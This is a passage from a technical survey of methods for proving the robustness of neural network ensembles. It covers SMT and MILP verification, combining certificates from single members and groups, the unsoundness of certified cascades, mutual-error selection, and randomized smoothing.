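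### Ties, logits and images that are not digits

Some of Marabou's SAT answers were wrong. Kovács and colleagues checked the logs and found supposed counterexamples on which the two ensembles made the same prediction. They attribute the errors to the tolerance, saying that the values differed by less than 0.001.

That explanation seems incomplete, because the encoding requires a gap of at least 0.001 in the second ensemble. It allows ties in the first. Suppose the first ensemble gives digits 3 and 8 a sum of 5 each, and the second gives them 4 and 4.5. The encoding accepts 3 as the first ensemble's winner and reports a disagreement, but the deployed code might break the tie in favour of 8, and then both ensembles answer 8. If this happened, the SAT answers may have been nearly right, because a very slight change to the input would usually produce a real disagreement, with 3 ahead in the first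 ensemble and 8 still ahead in the second. Requiring a gap in both ensembles would have avoided the ambiguity.

The UNSAT answers to replacement queries are harder to explain. In tests on linear and dense ensembles, replacing a member changed the decision on average for 0.3 to 1.2 per cent of test images, or about 31 to 121 of MNIST's 10,000. If an UNSAT answer is correct, the two ensembles agree on every possible input, including every test image, except where the second ensemble's lead is below 0.001. A few ensembles may be that stable, but running both versions on the test images would have been a quick check.

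The tests averaged probabilities but the proofs summed logits, and this mismatch may matter more here than usual. Training on seven digits keeps pushing down the logits of the three missing ones, so a faulty member may give a missing digit an extremely low score. Suppose four intact members each score 1 above 7 by 4 logits, and the faulty member, trained without 1s, scores 7 above 1 by 20. Summing the logits puts 7 ahead by 4. When probabilities are averaged, the faulty member contributes at most a fifth of the total, and 1 gets a probability of about 0.79 if only these two classes matter. Summing logits in the proofs may therefore exaggerate how much damage one faulty member can do.

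The mismatch is easy to handle when the solver returns SAT, because one can run the counterexample through the real ensemble, softmax included, and see whether the decision changes. An UNSAT answer comes with no input to try, so it can't be checked this way.

Most of the counterexamples probably look nothing like digits. The queries don't restrict inputs to a perturbation ball, so the solver may use any pixel pattern that satisfies the constraints, and Kovács and colleagues describe the inputs it found as artificially crafted. In the tests, a faulty member lowered accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points. These results are compatible because two ensembles can disagree about some strange patterns and still agree about nearly all real digits. The tests are more informative than the SAT answers for a user who wants to know whether the system will keep reading digits correctly after a failure.

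Restricting inputs to a ball around each test image would have made the queries more relevant. It would probably also have made them easier, because nearly every ReLU in a dense member is likely to be unstable when inputs range freely.

### Changing the number of members

Kovács and colleagues always use ensembles of five networks and give no results for a single network. Their removal queries contain one network fewer than their replacement queries, but the two kinds of query also test different things, so the difference in running time does not isolate the effect of size.

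Research on optimisation gives better evidence on size. *Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks* (Wang, Lozano and colleagues, 2021) looks for the input that gives the highest average output, for instance the mix of ingredients that an ensemble predicts will make the strongest concrete. This is close to verification, because the solver has to prove that no other input gives a higher output, much as a robustness proof shows that a wrong class's lead never rises above zero.

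They varied the number of members, the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons per layer, with three random instances for each combination and a time limit of one hour. The table gives average times in seconds for their baseline, an existing method for single networks that they ran in Gurobi on the whole ensemble. Unfinished runs count as 3,600 seconds. Beale and Spring are standard test functions with two and five inputs, and Wine predicts a wine's quality from eleven measurements.

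| Members | Layers × neurons | Total ReLUs | Beale | Spring | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 × 20 | 120 | 1 | 2 | 78 |
| 5 | 2 × 20 | 200 | 5 | 40 | None solved |
| 3 | 2 × 40 | 240 | 8 | 2,817 (1 of 3 solved) | None solved |
| 3 | 4 × 20 | 240 | 29 | 2,595 (1 of 3 solved) | None solved |
| 5 | 2 × 40 | 400 | 27 | None solved | None solved |
| 5 | 4 × 20 | 400 | 178 | None solved | None solved |
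| 3 | 4 × 40 | 480 | None solved | None solved | None solved |

Going from three small members to five made Spring take twenty times as long and left Wine unsolved. The total number of ReLUs also rose by two thirds, so the rows don't show whether the added members or the added ReLUs were responsible.

The rows with similar ReLU totals suggest that the width and depth of the members matter more than how many there are. On Spring, five members with 200 ReLUs in total took 40 seconds, while three larger members with 240 were usually unfinished after an hour. On Beale, five members with 400 ReLUs in two layers took 27 seconds, while the solver failed every time on three members with 480 in four layers. The ensemble with more members was easier in both comparisons, but the totals do not match exactly, and three instances per cell is a small sample. The number of inputs also matters, since networks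 of the same size are far harder for Wine than for Beale.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a faster algorithm. It first computes tighter bounds for the neurons that matter most, one member at a time. If the problem is still unsolved after three minutes of search, it switches to a Lagrangian decomposition, which drops the constraints linking the parts of a problem and penalizes violations of them instead. For the Spring ensembles with five members and 400 ReLUs in two layers, the new algorithm solved all three instances in an average of 202 seconds, while the baseline solved none.

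The new algorithm never reached the decomposition on those instances, so the whole gain came from techniques that work equally well on a single network. The decomposition did help on Wine, where the algorithm solved two of the three instances with five members and 200 ReLUs. Better methods for single networks seem to apply directly to ensembles, at least ones of this size.

### The missing experiment with GPU-based verifiers

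All of these experiments used Z3, Gurobi or Marabou. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test in which a GPU-based verifier such as $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN decides queries about a whole ensemble. The softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues cover ensembles of five, but that method is incomplete.

Size is not the obstacle for small dense ensembles. The largest dense query that Kovács and colleagues posed has 384 ReLUs. In the 2026 competition reported by Ladner and colleagues, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN handled some single classifiers with far more. The queries about those classifiers used perturbation balls, and an ensemble experiment could use them too.

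Memory could be a problem for larger members. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, standard implementations of bound propagation keep all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one accelerator, so its memory limits the size of the network. They adapt two methods from large-model training to divide the weights and coefficients among several accelerators. An ensemble should be unusually easy to divide this way because its members exchange nothing until the combination rule. Each accelerator could hold one member and pass on only the bounds on its logits, expressed in terms of the shared input.

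To isolate the effect of ensemble size, an experiment would need to keep the total number of ReLUs fixed. One could train one digit classifier with 150 hidden neurons, three with 50 each and five with 30 each, average the logits within each group, and run the same verifier on the same perturbation balls. All three merged networks would have the same shape. The groups might still differ in accuracy and in how many ReLUs are unstable, so one would have to report both. The networks are small enough to train in minutes, and existing verifiers accept them.

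## Proofs built from checks on single members and small groups

A verifier can sometimes prove a property of an ensemble by checking its members one at a time, or in pairs or triples, and then combining the results with a mathematical rule. These checks are smaller than a check of the whole ensemble and can run in parallel. The combining rule has to be sound, and one that researchers introduced in 2018 was not.

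### Counting certificates

A certificate is a proof that a network's decision stays the same throughout a perturbation ball. A majority vote is robust if more than half of the members are, so an ensemble of $k$ members needs $\lfloor k/2\rfloor+1$ certificates for the same class.

The certificates must also cover the same ball. If their radii differ, the vote is safe only up to the largest radius at which a majority of the vote is still certified. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) gives a rule for members with unequal weights, which sorts them by certified radius, largest first, and adds their weights until the sum exceeds half the total. The ensemble's radius is that of the last member added. For five equally weighted members that all choose the right class, with radii of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the ensemble's radius is 0.2.

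### Adding up margins

A majority of certificates is not enough when the ensemble averages logits, because one member with a large error can outweigh several correct ones. The verifier needs to know how large each member's lead is. Let $g_{m,i}(x)$ be member $m$'s logit for the correct class minus its logit for wrong class $i$, and let $b_{m,i}$ be a proved lower limit on this lead throughout the ball. Then for every $x$ in the ball,

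$$\frac1k\sum_{m=1}^{k} g_{m,i}(x)\;\ge\;\frac1k\sum_{m=1}^{k} b_{m,i}.$$

If the right-hand side is positive for every wrong class, the ensemble is robust. Three members with guaranteed margins of 3, $-1$ and 1 give the ensemble a margin of at least 1, even though the second member may be wrong somewhere in the ball. With guaranteed margins of 1, 1 and $-5$, the lower bound is $-1$, so the rule does not prove the ensemble robust, although two of the three members are.

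Averaging the members' leads over each wrong class separately can give a stronger guarantee than averaging their overall margins. Suppose one member scores the correct class above dog by at least 3 and above fox by at least $-1$, and another scores it above dog by at least $-1$ and above fox by at least 3. Each member has a guaranteed margin of only $-1$, so averaging the margins also gives $-1$, but the average lead over each animal is at least 1.

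The rule still loses information when members fail at different points. In the earlier example of two members with margins $0.5+x$ and $0.5-x$, for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, each margin can fall to $-0.5$, so the rule gives a limit of $-0.5$ instead of the true 0.5. The rule combines the first member's worst case, at $x=-1$, with the second's, at $x=1$, and no single input produces both.

Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, avoid some of this loss. Their method, RobBoost, uses bound propagation to find a linear lower limit on each member's lead. The limit has the value $c_m$ at the centre of the ball and slopes $L_m$ in the input's coordinates. RobBoost adds these linear functions, with weights $\alpha_m$ that sum to 1, before looking for the worst input. Because slopes with opposite signs cancel, the result is at least as good as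 the weighted average of the separate limits:

$$\sum_m\alpha_m c_m-\varepsilon\Bigl\|\sum_m\alpha_m L_m\Bigr\|_1\;\ge\;\sum_m\alpha_m\bigl(c_m-\varepsilon\|L_m\|_1\bigr).$$

In the example, the slopes cancel completely and RobBoost finds the true limit, as bound propagation on the merged network does. But handling the members separately lets a developer compute the linear limits once and then try many sets of weights.

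Zhang and colleagues choose the weights to maximise the guaranteed margins on training images. They first rescale each member's logits, because multiplying a member's logits by ten does not change its own decisions but gives it ten times the influence in an average. With twelve digit classifiers and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, 36 per cent of images had no certificate with equal weights, compared with 34 per cent with optimised weights. This small gain comes from the weights, since both ensembles used the same members.

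### Specialists that cover for one another

Jonas and Evans tested majority voting, averaging and unanimity as combination rules on handwritten digits. Under unanimity, the ensemble answers only if all members agree and otherwise rejects the input. One robust member makes a unanimous ensemble safe, because the ensemble can't accept a wrong class unless that member also chooses it.

Each member was trained to resist attacks on images of particular digits, with one digit per member in the ten-member ensemble, two in the five-member ensembles, and five in the two-member ensembles. The ensembles were then certified at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 with a fast, incomplete method based on linear relaxation.

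| Members | Digits on which each member resists attack | Certified, unanimity | Certified, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| 2 | Even or odd | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| 2 | Five that look alike | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| 5 | Two with the same remainder modulo 5 | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| 5 | Two that look alike | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| 10 | One | 85.4% | 85.6% |

With majority voting, separate checks on the five members certified almost no images. Jonas and Evans conclude that such checks are almost useless for large majority ensembles, but the way the members were trained explains much of this result. The member trained to protect 0 and 5 was provably robust on 88.0 per cent of images of those digits and 16.7 per cent of all images. Those digits make up about a fifth of the data, so nearly all its certificates were for them. Most images therefore had only one robust member, which is enough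 under unanimous voting, while majority voting requires three. Members trained to be robust on all digits would do much better under majority voting.

Jonas and Evans also prove that if an averaging ensemble is robust in a ball, the same members combined by unanimity are safe there. If every member chose the same wrong class on some input, that class would average at least as high as the correct one. The averaging figures therefore hold for unanimity too, and analysing the members jointly adds between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points to what the separate checks establish. The theorem does not extend to majority voting, because the correct class can have the highest average and still lose the vote.

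The unanimity figures measure a weaker kind of safety, because an attacker may still be able to make the ensemble reject an input. Even without an attack, the ten-member ensemble rejected 9.7 per cent of test images. Its error rate was 0.1 per cent, compared with 5.0 per cent for the single network and 1.5 per cent for averaging.

The table probably overstates the benefit of having several members. All the networks had the same architecture, so the ten-member ensemble was ten times as large as the single network. A larger single network might also have done better, but Jonas and Evans did not train one.

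How the members specialise also matters. When Jonas and Evans trained one member to resist attacks that change its answer to an even digit, and another to resist attacks that change it to an odd one, they could certify only 35.6 per cent of images. An attack on an image of a 3 can change the answer to an even digit or to another odd one, so neither member protects it completely.

### Small gaps in anomaly detection

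An anomaly detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection* (2022), Böing, Klüttermann and Müller verified an ensemble of a thousand such detectors by checking its members one at a time.

Each member $f_i$ is a small ReLU network that receives a random selection of the input's features. Training pushes its output towards a constant $q_i$ on normal data, so a large deviation suggests an anomaly. The ensemble's score is the square root of the average squared deviation. Böing and colleagues used an SMT solver and a binary search to find the largest deviation $w_i$ that member $i$ can reach in a ball. A larger deviation can only raise the score, so

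$$\max_{x}\,\text{score}(x)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i^{2}}.$$

If this limit is below $\tau$, no input in the ball raises an alarm. As before, the limit can be too high because different members may reach their largest deviations on different inputs.

The researchers measured this loss by building one bad input for the whole ensemble. The solver's worst input for a member usually moves every feature as far up or down as the ball allows. They moved each feature in the direction most common among the worst inputs for the members that use it. The ensemble's score on the resulting input is a lower limit on the true maximum. On 20 images of handwritten digits, the upper and lower limits differed by less than 2 per cent.

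Separate features do not explain such a small gap, because each member uses 32 of the 784 pixels and each pixel feeds about 41 members on average. If one input brings the ensemble's score so close to the limit, most members must be near their largest deviations on that input. Checking members separately therefore loses little precision here, but the ensemble also gains little robustness from differences between its members.

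The results also show which members deviate most. Böing and colleagues removed members in order of their largest deviation until the limit fell below the threshold. For one image, this left 856 of 1,000 members, and the ensemble still distinguished anomalies about as well. The reduced ensemble also had lower limits around other images, but the guarantee applied only to the ball used to choose which members to remove.

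Verification time grows linearly with the number of members. It stayed roughly constant across eight datasets with 10 to 561 features because the members stayed the same size. Verification of an ensemble of autoencoders, whose members grow with the number of features, timed out on the largest dataset.

The guarantee rules out only false alarms caused by small changes to a normal input. An intruder wants to make an anomalous input look normal. To prove that small changes cannot do this, a verifier would need each member's smallest deviation instead of its largest. Removing the most sensitive members could make that proof harder.

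### How a cascade misuses certificates

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, combined certified classifiers in a cascade. The cascade tries its members in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that has a certificate for the input. If no member has one, it returns the last member's answer. Wong and colleagues trained each later member on the examples the earlier ones could not certify, and counted the cascade as robust wherever any member had a certificate.

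*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that this rule is unsound even if every member's certificates are correct. For example, suppose inputs are points on a line and $\varepsilon$ is 1. Member A labels points below 1 "dog" and points above 1 "cat". Member B does the same with its boundary at $-2$.

| Input | Member A | Member B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
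| 0.5 | Dog, no certificate (0.5 from its boundary) | Cat, certificate | Cat |
| $-0.3$ | Dog, certificate (1.3 from its boundary) | Cat, certificate | Dog |

At 0.5 the cascade returns "cat" with B's certificate, which guarantees that B's answer stays the same up to a distance of 1. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the cascade will keep using B. At $-0.3$, only 0.8 away, B still answers "cat", but A now has a certificate and comes first in the order, so the cascade returns "dog".

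Taking the best of several certificates is sound if they all concern the same function. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) calculates several certified radii for a single model and uses the largest. If one calculation proves that the model's answer is constant within a radius of 0.3, that proof holds even if the other calculations give smaller radii. In a cascade, the certificates concern different functions, so this reasoning does not apply.

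The proof of unsoundness also suggests a correct rule, though not a useful one. If a member has a certificate at a nearby point $x'$, it must give the same answer at $x$ as at $x'$, because $x$ lies in the ball around $x'$. So if all members agree at $x$, none of them can have a certificate for a different answer anywhere in the ball around $x$. The last member could still give a different answer there, because it may answer without a certificate. A cascade is therefore robust at $x$ if all members agree at $x$ and the last one has a certificate there. Under this rule, the cascade never certifies an input that its last member could not certify alone.

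*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) uses a similar cascade in learning theory, but it bounds the probability that a random input has a perturbation that fools the cascade. The counterexample does not refute this guarantee, which is an average over many inputs, but the guarantee cannot certify a particular input.

### Attacks on the published cascades

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this flaw and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. The attack selects a member that disagrees with the cascade's answer, then searches the ball for an input where that member has a certificate and no earlier member does. It also tries to reach the last member by searching for an input where none of the others has a certificate. The table gives results for some of the 15 cascades, as percentages of test images.

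| Dataset and perturbation | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed certified | Cascade, correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 per pixel | 95.5 | 96.3 | 11.2 |
| Digits, 0.3 per pixel | 56.2 | 65.4 | 7.7 |
| Digits, Euclidean distance 1.58 | 44.0 | 74.5 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 52.7 | 64.9 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 16.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 36/255 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 57.2 |

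The attack found counterexamples for 89 per cent of the images that the cascade in the first row had supposedly certified. The cascade's best member, used alone, would have provided valid certificates for nearly all of those images.

The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade under attack is "almost always" less accurate than the certified accuracy of its best member, but their results show this for only 7 of the 15 cascades, all seven of which classify digits. The other eight may still be less robust than their best members, because a stronger attack might find more counterexamples. To save time, the researchers used logits to estimate whether a member would have a certificate. On one digit cascade, an attack that computed the actual certificates reduced accuracy to 4.9 per cent instead of 7.7.

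### Voting with certificates

As a remedy, Mangal and colleagues propose a vote that takes account of which members have certificates. Let $C_j$ be the total weight of the members with a certificate for class $j$, and let $U$ be the total weight of those without one. The ensemble has a certificate for its winning class $y$ if

$$C_y\;>\;U+C_j\qquad\text{for every other class } j.$$

Members with certificates can't change their votes within the ball. In the worst case, all the others switch to the same rival, so $y$ is sure to win if its certified votes outweigh any rival's certified votes plus all the uncertified ones. For example, suppose nine members have equal weights, with four certified for cat, two for dog, two for fox and one uncertified. Cat wins because 4 is greater than $2+1$. This covers ensembles in which the class with the most votes wins, even if it has fewer than half.

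How well this works depends on how the members' certified images overlap. Mangal and colleagues give an example with three members, each certified on 50 of 100 images. If every certified image has exactly two certificates, the ensemble is certified on 75 images. But if all three members are certified on the same 25 images and the other 75 images have one certificate each, the ensemble is certified on only 25.

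The members of the published cascades were almost useless for voting, because their training had given them certificates for different images. With equal weights, one ensemble of six digit classifiers was certified on 0.01 per cent of images. Optimising the weights gave the first member 99.6 per cent of the total weight, so the ensemble only matched that member's own result.

Mangal and colleagues then trained three members independently in each of eight settings. Equal voting always had lower certified accuracy than the best member, by 0.05 to 9 percentage points. They attribute this to the members overlapping too much and having almost no diversity. This explanation does not fit the largest difference, on CIFAR-10, where the best member was certified on 46.1 per cent of images and the vote on 37.1. With the unsound cascade built from the same three members, 52.3 per cent of images counted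 as certified, and at least one member had a certificate for the right class on each of them. So on at least 15 per cent of images, exactly one member had such a certificate.

The voting rule can't certify those images, but the vote may still be robust on many of them. The vote fails only if the two members without the right certificate are both wrong on the same input, and one query about that pair would determine whether this can happen.

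### From single members to groups

For an odd number of members $k$, the correct class keeps its majority unless at least $(k+1)/2$ members are wrong on the same input. A verifier can check, for every group of that size, whether the ball contains an input on which the whole group errs. If every answer is UNSAT, the correct class keeps its majority throughout the ball. If any answer is SAT, the correct class loses its majority on the counterexample, though a wrong class doesn't necessarily win, because the members can choose different wrong classes.

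| Members | Size of each group | Groups to check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 35 |
| 9 | 5 | 126 |
| 15 | 8 | 6,435 |

Unlike the rules based on single members, these checks lose no precision when members fail at different points. With a complete verifier and enough time, they determine whether the correct class keeps its majority. For five members with 30 ReLUs each, they replace one 150-ReLU query with ten 90-ReLU queries. But each group still contains more than half of the ensemble, so each query gets larger as $k$ grows, and the number of queries grows exponentially.

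Results for smaller groups can eliminate many of these checks. If one member is robust, no group that contains it can err together, so only four of the ten triples in a five-member ensemble need checking. If two members are robust, only one triple remains. A proof that two members cannot err together also shows that no larger group containing both can.

Four pair proofs can be enough for a five-member ensemble. Suppose A and B form one group, C, D and E form another, and no two members of the same group have a mutual error. Any three members include two from the same group, so no three can err together. This takes one proof for A and B and three for the pairs among C, D and E.

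### Choosing members by their shared errors

Amir and colleagues used pair checks to select an ensemble's members, not to certify the ensemble. Ten trained networks form only 45 pairs but 252 possible ensembles of five, and comparing those ensembles directly would mean running hard queries on each one.

Their method starts from agreement points, which are images that all the networks classify alike, and in the experiments they used only correctly classified ones. The mutual error score of a pair is the fraction of balls around these points in which the two networks have a mutual error, not necessarily with the same wrong class:

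$$\mathrm{ME}(N_a,N_b)=\frac{\text{number of balls with a mutual error}}{\text{number of balls}}.$$

A member's uniqueness score in an ensemble of $k$ members is 1 minus its average mutual error score with the others:

$$\mathrm{US}(N_a)=1-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{b\ne a}\mathrm{ME}(N_a,N_b).$$

The selection procedure starts with an arbitrary ensemble and finds a member with a low uniqueness score. It then finds the unused network that would have the highest score alongside the remaining members, and swaps the two if the new network's score is higher than the old member's. Each swap reduces the number of mutual errors on the agreement points, so the procedure must eventually stop. It may not find the best ensemble, because it changes only one member at a time.

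Amir and colleagues trained ten small digit classifiers and divided them arbitrarily into two ensembles of five. Each ensemble has ten pairs of members, so testing every pair on 200 images of the digit 0 at six values of $\varepsilon$ took $10\times200\times6=12{,}000$ queries per ensemble. They gave Marabou up to two hours for each query. The table totals the results for each $\varepsilon$, with 2,000 queries per ensemble in each row.

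| $\varepsilon$ | First ensemble: mutual error found | First ensemble: UNSAT | First ensemble: timed out | Second ensemble: mutual error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 1,986 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 198 | 1,801 | 1 | 47 |
| 0.03 | 652 | 1,310 | 38 | 182 |
| 0.04 | 1,199 | 712 | 89 | 465 |
| 0.05 | 1,558 | 343 | 99 | 827 |
| 0.06 | 1,743 | 180 | 77 | 1,185 |

The first ensemble had about twice as many mutual errors as the second, although it was slightly more accurate on ordinary test images, at 97.8 against 97.3 per cent. Individual accuracy was just as misleading about mutual errors. Network 2 was the most accurate member of the first ensemble, but at $\varepsilon=0.02$ it had mutual errors in 93 of its 800 queries, which gave it the lowest uniqueness score of the five, $1-93/800=88.4$ per cent.

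Network 9, from the second ensemble, would have scored 97.9 per cent in its place. Replacing either network 2 or network 5 with network 9 made the first ensemble clearly more robust on 200 random test images of all digits and changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. As a control, Amir and colleagues replaced the best members of the second ensemble with a low-scoring network, which made that ensemble less robust.

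They repeated the experiment with images of clothing, making two swaps in succession. Robustness again rose with the good replacements and fell with the bad ones, except in one result, which they attribute to timeouts. However, scores computed from images of coats did not predict robustness on other kinds of clothing, so they recommend choosing agreement points from all classes.

Measuring the robustness of the whole ensembles required merging all five members, and 35 per cent of those queries on digits timed out after 24 hours. Only about 1 per cent of the pair queries timed out, and most took a few seconds.

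### Attacks instead of proofs

An attack can also find mutual errors without a solver. Amir and colleagues adapted standard gradient attacks to fool two networks at once and ran three versions on all 108,000 pair queries. Marabou found mutual errors in 49,978 cases, and the best attack found them in 27,703. The gap was largest on digits, where that attack found a third as many as Marabou.

Because attacks miss so many errors, they make ensembles look safer than they are. On digits, the best attack gave the two original ensembles average uniqueness scores of 83 and 93 per cent, while the verifier gave 55 and 77. Both methods ranked the second ensemble higher, so an attack may sometimes be good enough for choosing members. On the clothing data, however, the attack could not separate the two original ensembles. Its average scores for them differed by only 0.01 percentage points, while the verifier's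 differed by 2 points.

The attacks extended two simple methods that take one or more steps along the gradient. A modern attack with many random starting points would probably close part of the gap.

### Why the scores do not certify an ensemble

A uniqueness score is an average over many balls, so a high score does not prove that any particular ball is safe. A low score also does not prove that a vote can fail, because all ten pairs in a five-member ensemble could have mutual errors in the same ball, each pair on a different input. At most two members would then be wrong on any input, so the correct class would always keep its majority.

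The answers to individual queries give more information than the scores. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, Marabou failed to prove the absence of a mutual error in 199 of the first ensemble's pair queries. Three members can err together in a ball only if all three pairs among them lack a proof there, so this is possible in at most 66 of the 200 balls. A majority vote would therefore be robust in at least 134 balls, and showing this requires no query about three or more members. At $\varepsilon=0.03$ there are 690 unproved pairs, too many for this counting argument, though the pattern of answers within each ball might still prove some balls safe.

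The published answers do not provide such a proof, partly because Amir and colleagues saved time by checking only whether the runner-up class on the original image could overtake the correct one. If the runner-up for an image of a 0 is 6, an UNSAT answer does not rule out that both networks call some nearby image a 2. Extending the query to every incorrect class would be simple, but it might return SAT more often.

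The ensembles Amir and colleagues study also average the members' outputs instead of taking a majority vote. An averaging ensemble can fail without any mutual error if one member is wrong by a large enough margin. Amir and colleagues acknowledge this in explaining why they did not simply attack the averaged output to find mutual errors. Their experiments therefore support the link between mutual errors and robustness for averaging ensembles but do not prove it.

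### Selecting networks that agree

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), from the same group, also uses pair checks, this time to identify which of several trained networks will work well on inputs unlike the training data. The method removes networks that disagree strongly with the rest, on the assumption that correct outputs tend to be similar while there are many ways to be wrong.

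For each pair of networks, a verifier uses binary search to find the largest distance between their outputs over a chosen set of inputs. Each query checks whether any input produces a distance above a given value, which halves the remaining range. Finding a distance between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes seven queries. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), an extended version, combines these distances into a disagreement score for each network. The procedure repeatedly discards high-scoring networks until the remaining scores are nearly identical.

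This method favours agreement, whereas the earlier one penalised networks for failing together. If all the networks make the same mistake, their disagreement is zero and this method can't detect it. Mutual error queries can, because they compare each network's output with a known correct label. But the correct label is known only near labelled examples, and this method is meant for inputs without labels.

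The distances could also help to certify an ensemble, although the two papers use them only for selection. Suppose each of one member's logits stays within 0.2 of the corresponding logit of every other member throughout a ball. The difference between any two logits then varies by at most 0.4 between that member and any other. If that member has a guaranteed margin above 0.4, all the members choose the correct class throughout the ball, and the ensemble is robust under both voting and averaging. Independently trained networks rarely agree so closely, so this would work best for nearly identical members, which are also the least useful to combine.

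## Guarantees from random sampling and from counting votes

The proofs described so far require a verifier to analyse the weights of at least one member. Other guarantees need only the networks' outputs, so researchers can obtain them for ensembles far too large for a solver. Randomised smoothing samples an ensemble's outputs on noisy copies of an input and computes a radius around that input within which the decision holds. Partition aggregation counts the members' votes and protects against corrupted training data.

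### From noisy copies to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave smoothing its standard form. Take any classifier $f$ and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\bigl(f(x+\eta)=c\bigr),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

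If $f$ chooses the top class with a probability of at least $p>\tfrac12$, then $g$ returns the same class for every input within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ means that 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With $\sigma=0.5$, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of about 0.64, and a probability of 0.99 gives about 1.16.

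The proof bounds how much an attacker can reduce the top class's probability by moving the input a distance $d$. The noisy copies of the moved input fall largely in the same region as before, so the top class can lose only part of its probability. The loss is greatest when $f$ has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move, which reduces the probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$. This stays above one half as long as $d<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, a move of 0.5 leaves the top class with a probability of at least 0.61. No larger radius can be proved from $p$ alone, because with a flat boundary the probability can fall to one half at exactly $d=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

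Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 fresh ones to compute a lower limit on $p$ with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the limit is one half or less, the method abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the limit is only 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 when $\sigma=0.5$.

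More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct on 67 per cent of images and certified as correct throughout that radius on 49 per cent. The best for a radius of 3 was correct on 44 per cent and certified on 12 per cent. No other certified defence had worked on full-resolution ImageNet at the time.

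These radii are not directly comparable with the per-pixel limits that solvers usually handle. A Euclidean radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 grey levels each. If every value can change at once, the largest change covered for each is the radius divided by the square root of the number of inputs. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers 2.3 grey levels on a CIFAR-10 image, but only a third of a grey level on an ImageNet photograph.

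### Treating the ensemble as one black box

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be a whole ensemble with any combination rule. Softmax and majority voting make the problem harder for a solver but don't affect smoothing, which uses only the class that the ensemble chooses for each noisy copy of the input.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of members, so a five-member ensemble needs 500,000 network evaluations per certificate instead of 100,000. Sadig and colleagues timed five-member ensembles at 162 to 171 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 33 seconds for one network. Those times almost certainly don't include full certification, since Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image with a network of the same depth, but the ratio of about five matches the number of members.

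Smoothing the whole ensemble can also give a larger radius than smoothing each member and counting the members' certificates. Suppose three members are each right on 70 per cent of the noisy copies, with $\sigma=0.5$, so that each has a radius of only 0.26. If no two are wrong on the same copy, their majority vote is right on every copy, and only the number of samples limits its radius.

The word "ensemble" has a second meaning in this literature. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the collection of answers that a single classifier gives to randomised inputs. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) reports a "notable lack" of theory on the certified robustness of majority votes, but its voters are copies of one network with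 randomly altered weights, not separately trained networks.

### What the certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to $g$, and the original ensemble $f$ may still have a counterexample close to the input. Suppose that $f$ has one input coordinate and is correct everywhere except on an interval of width 0.001 at a distance of 0.01 from $x$. With $\sigma=0.5$, fewer than one in a thousand noisy copies fall in that interval on average, so $g$ has a radius of about 1.58 even though $f$ fails at a distance of 0.01. A solver would correctly return SAT for $f$, which doesn't contradict the certificate for $g$.

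Sadig and colleagues state in their main corollary that the ensemble is robust within the radius, but the condition they prove is about the ensemble's smoothed version.

A developer who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which needs many noisy copies of the input for every decision. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph but 0.15 seconds to classify one from 100 copies. The classifier abstained on 12 per cent of photographs with 100 copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions inside the certified radius by moving the input to a point where two classes are almost equally likely.

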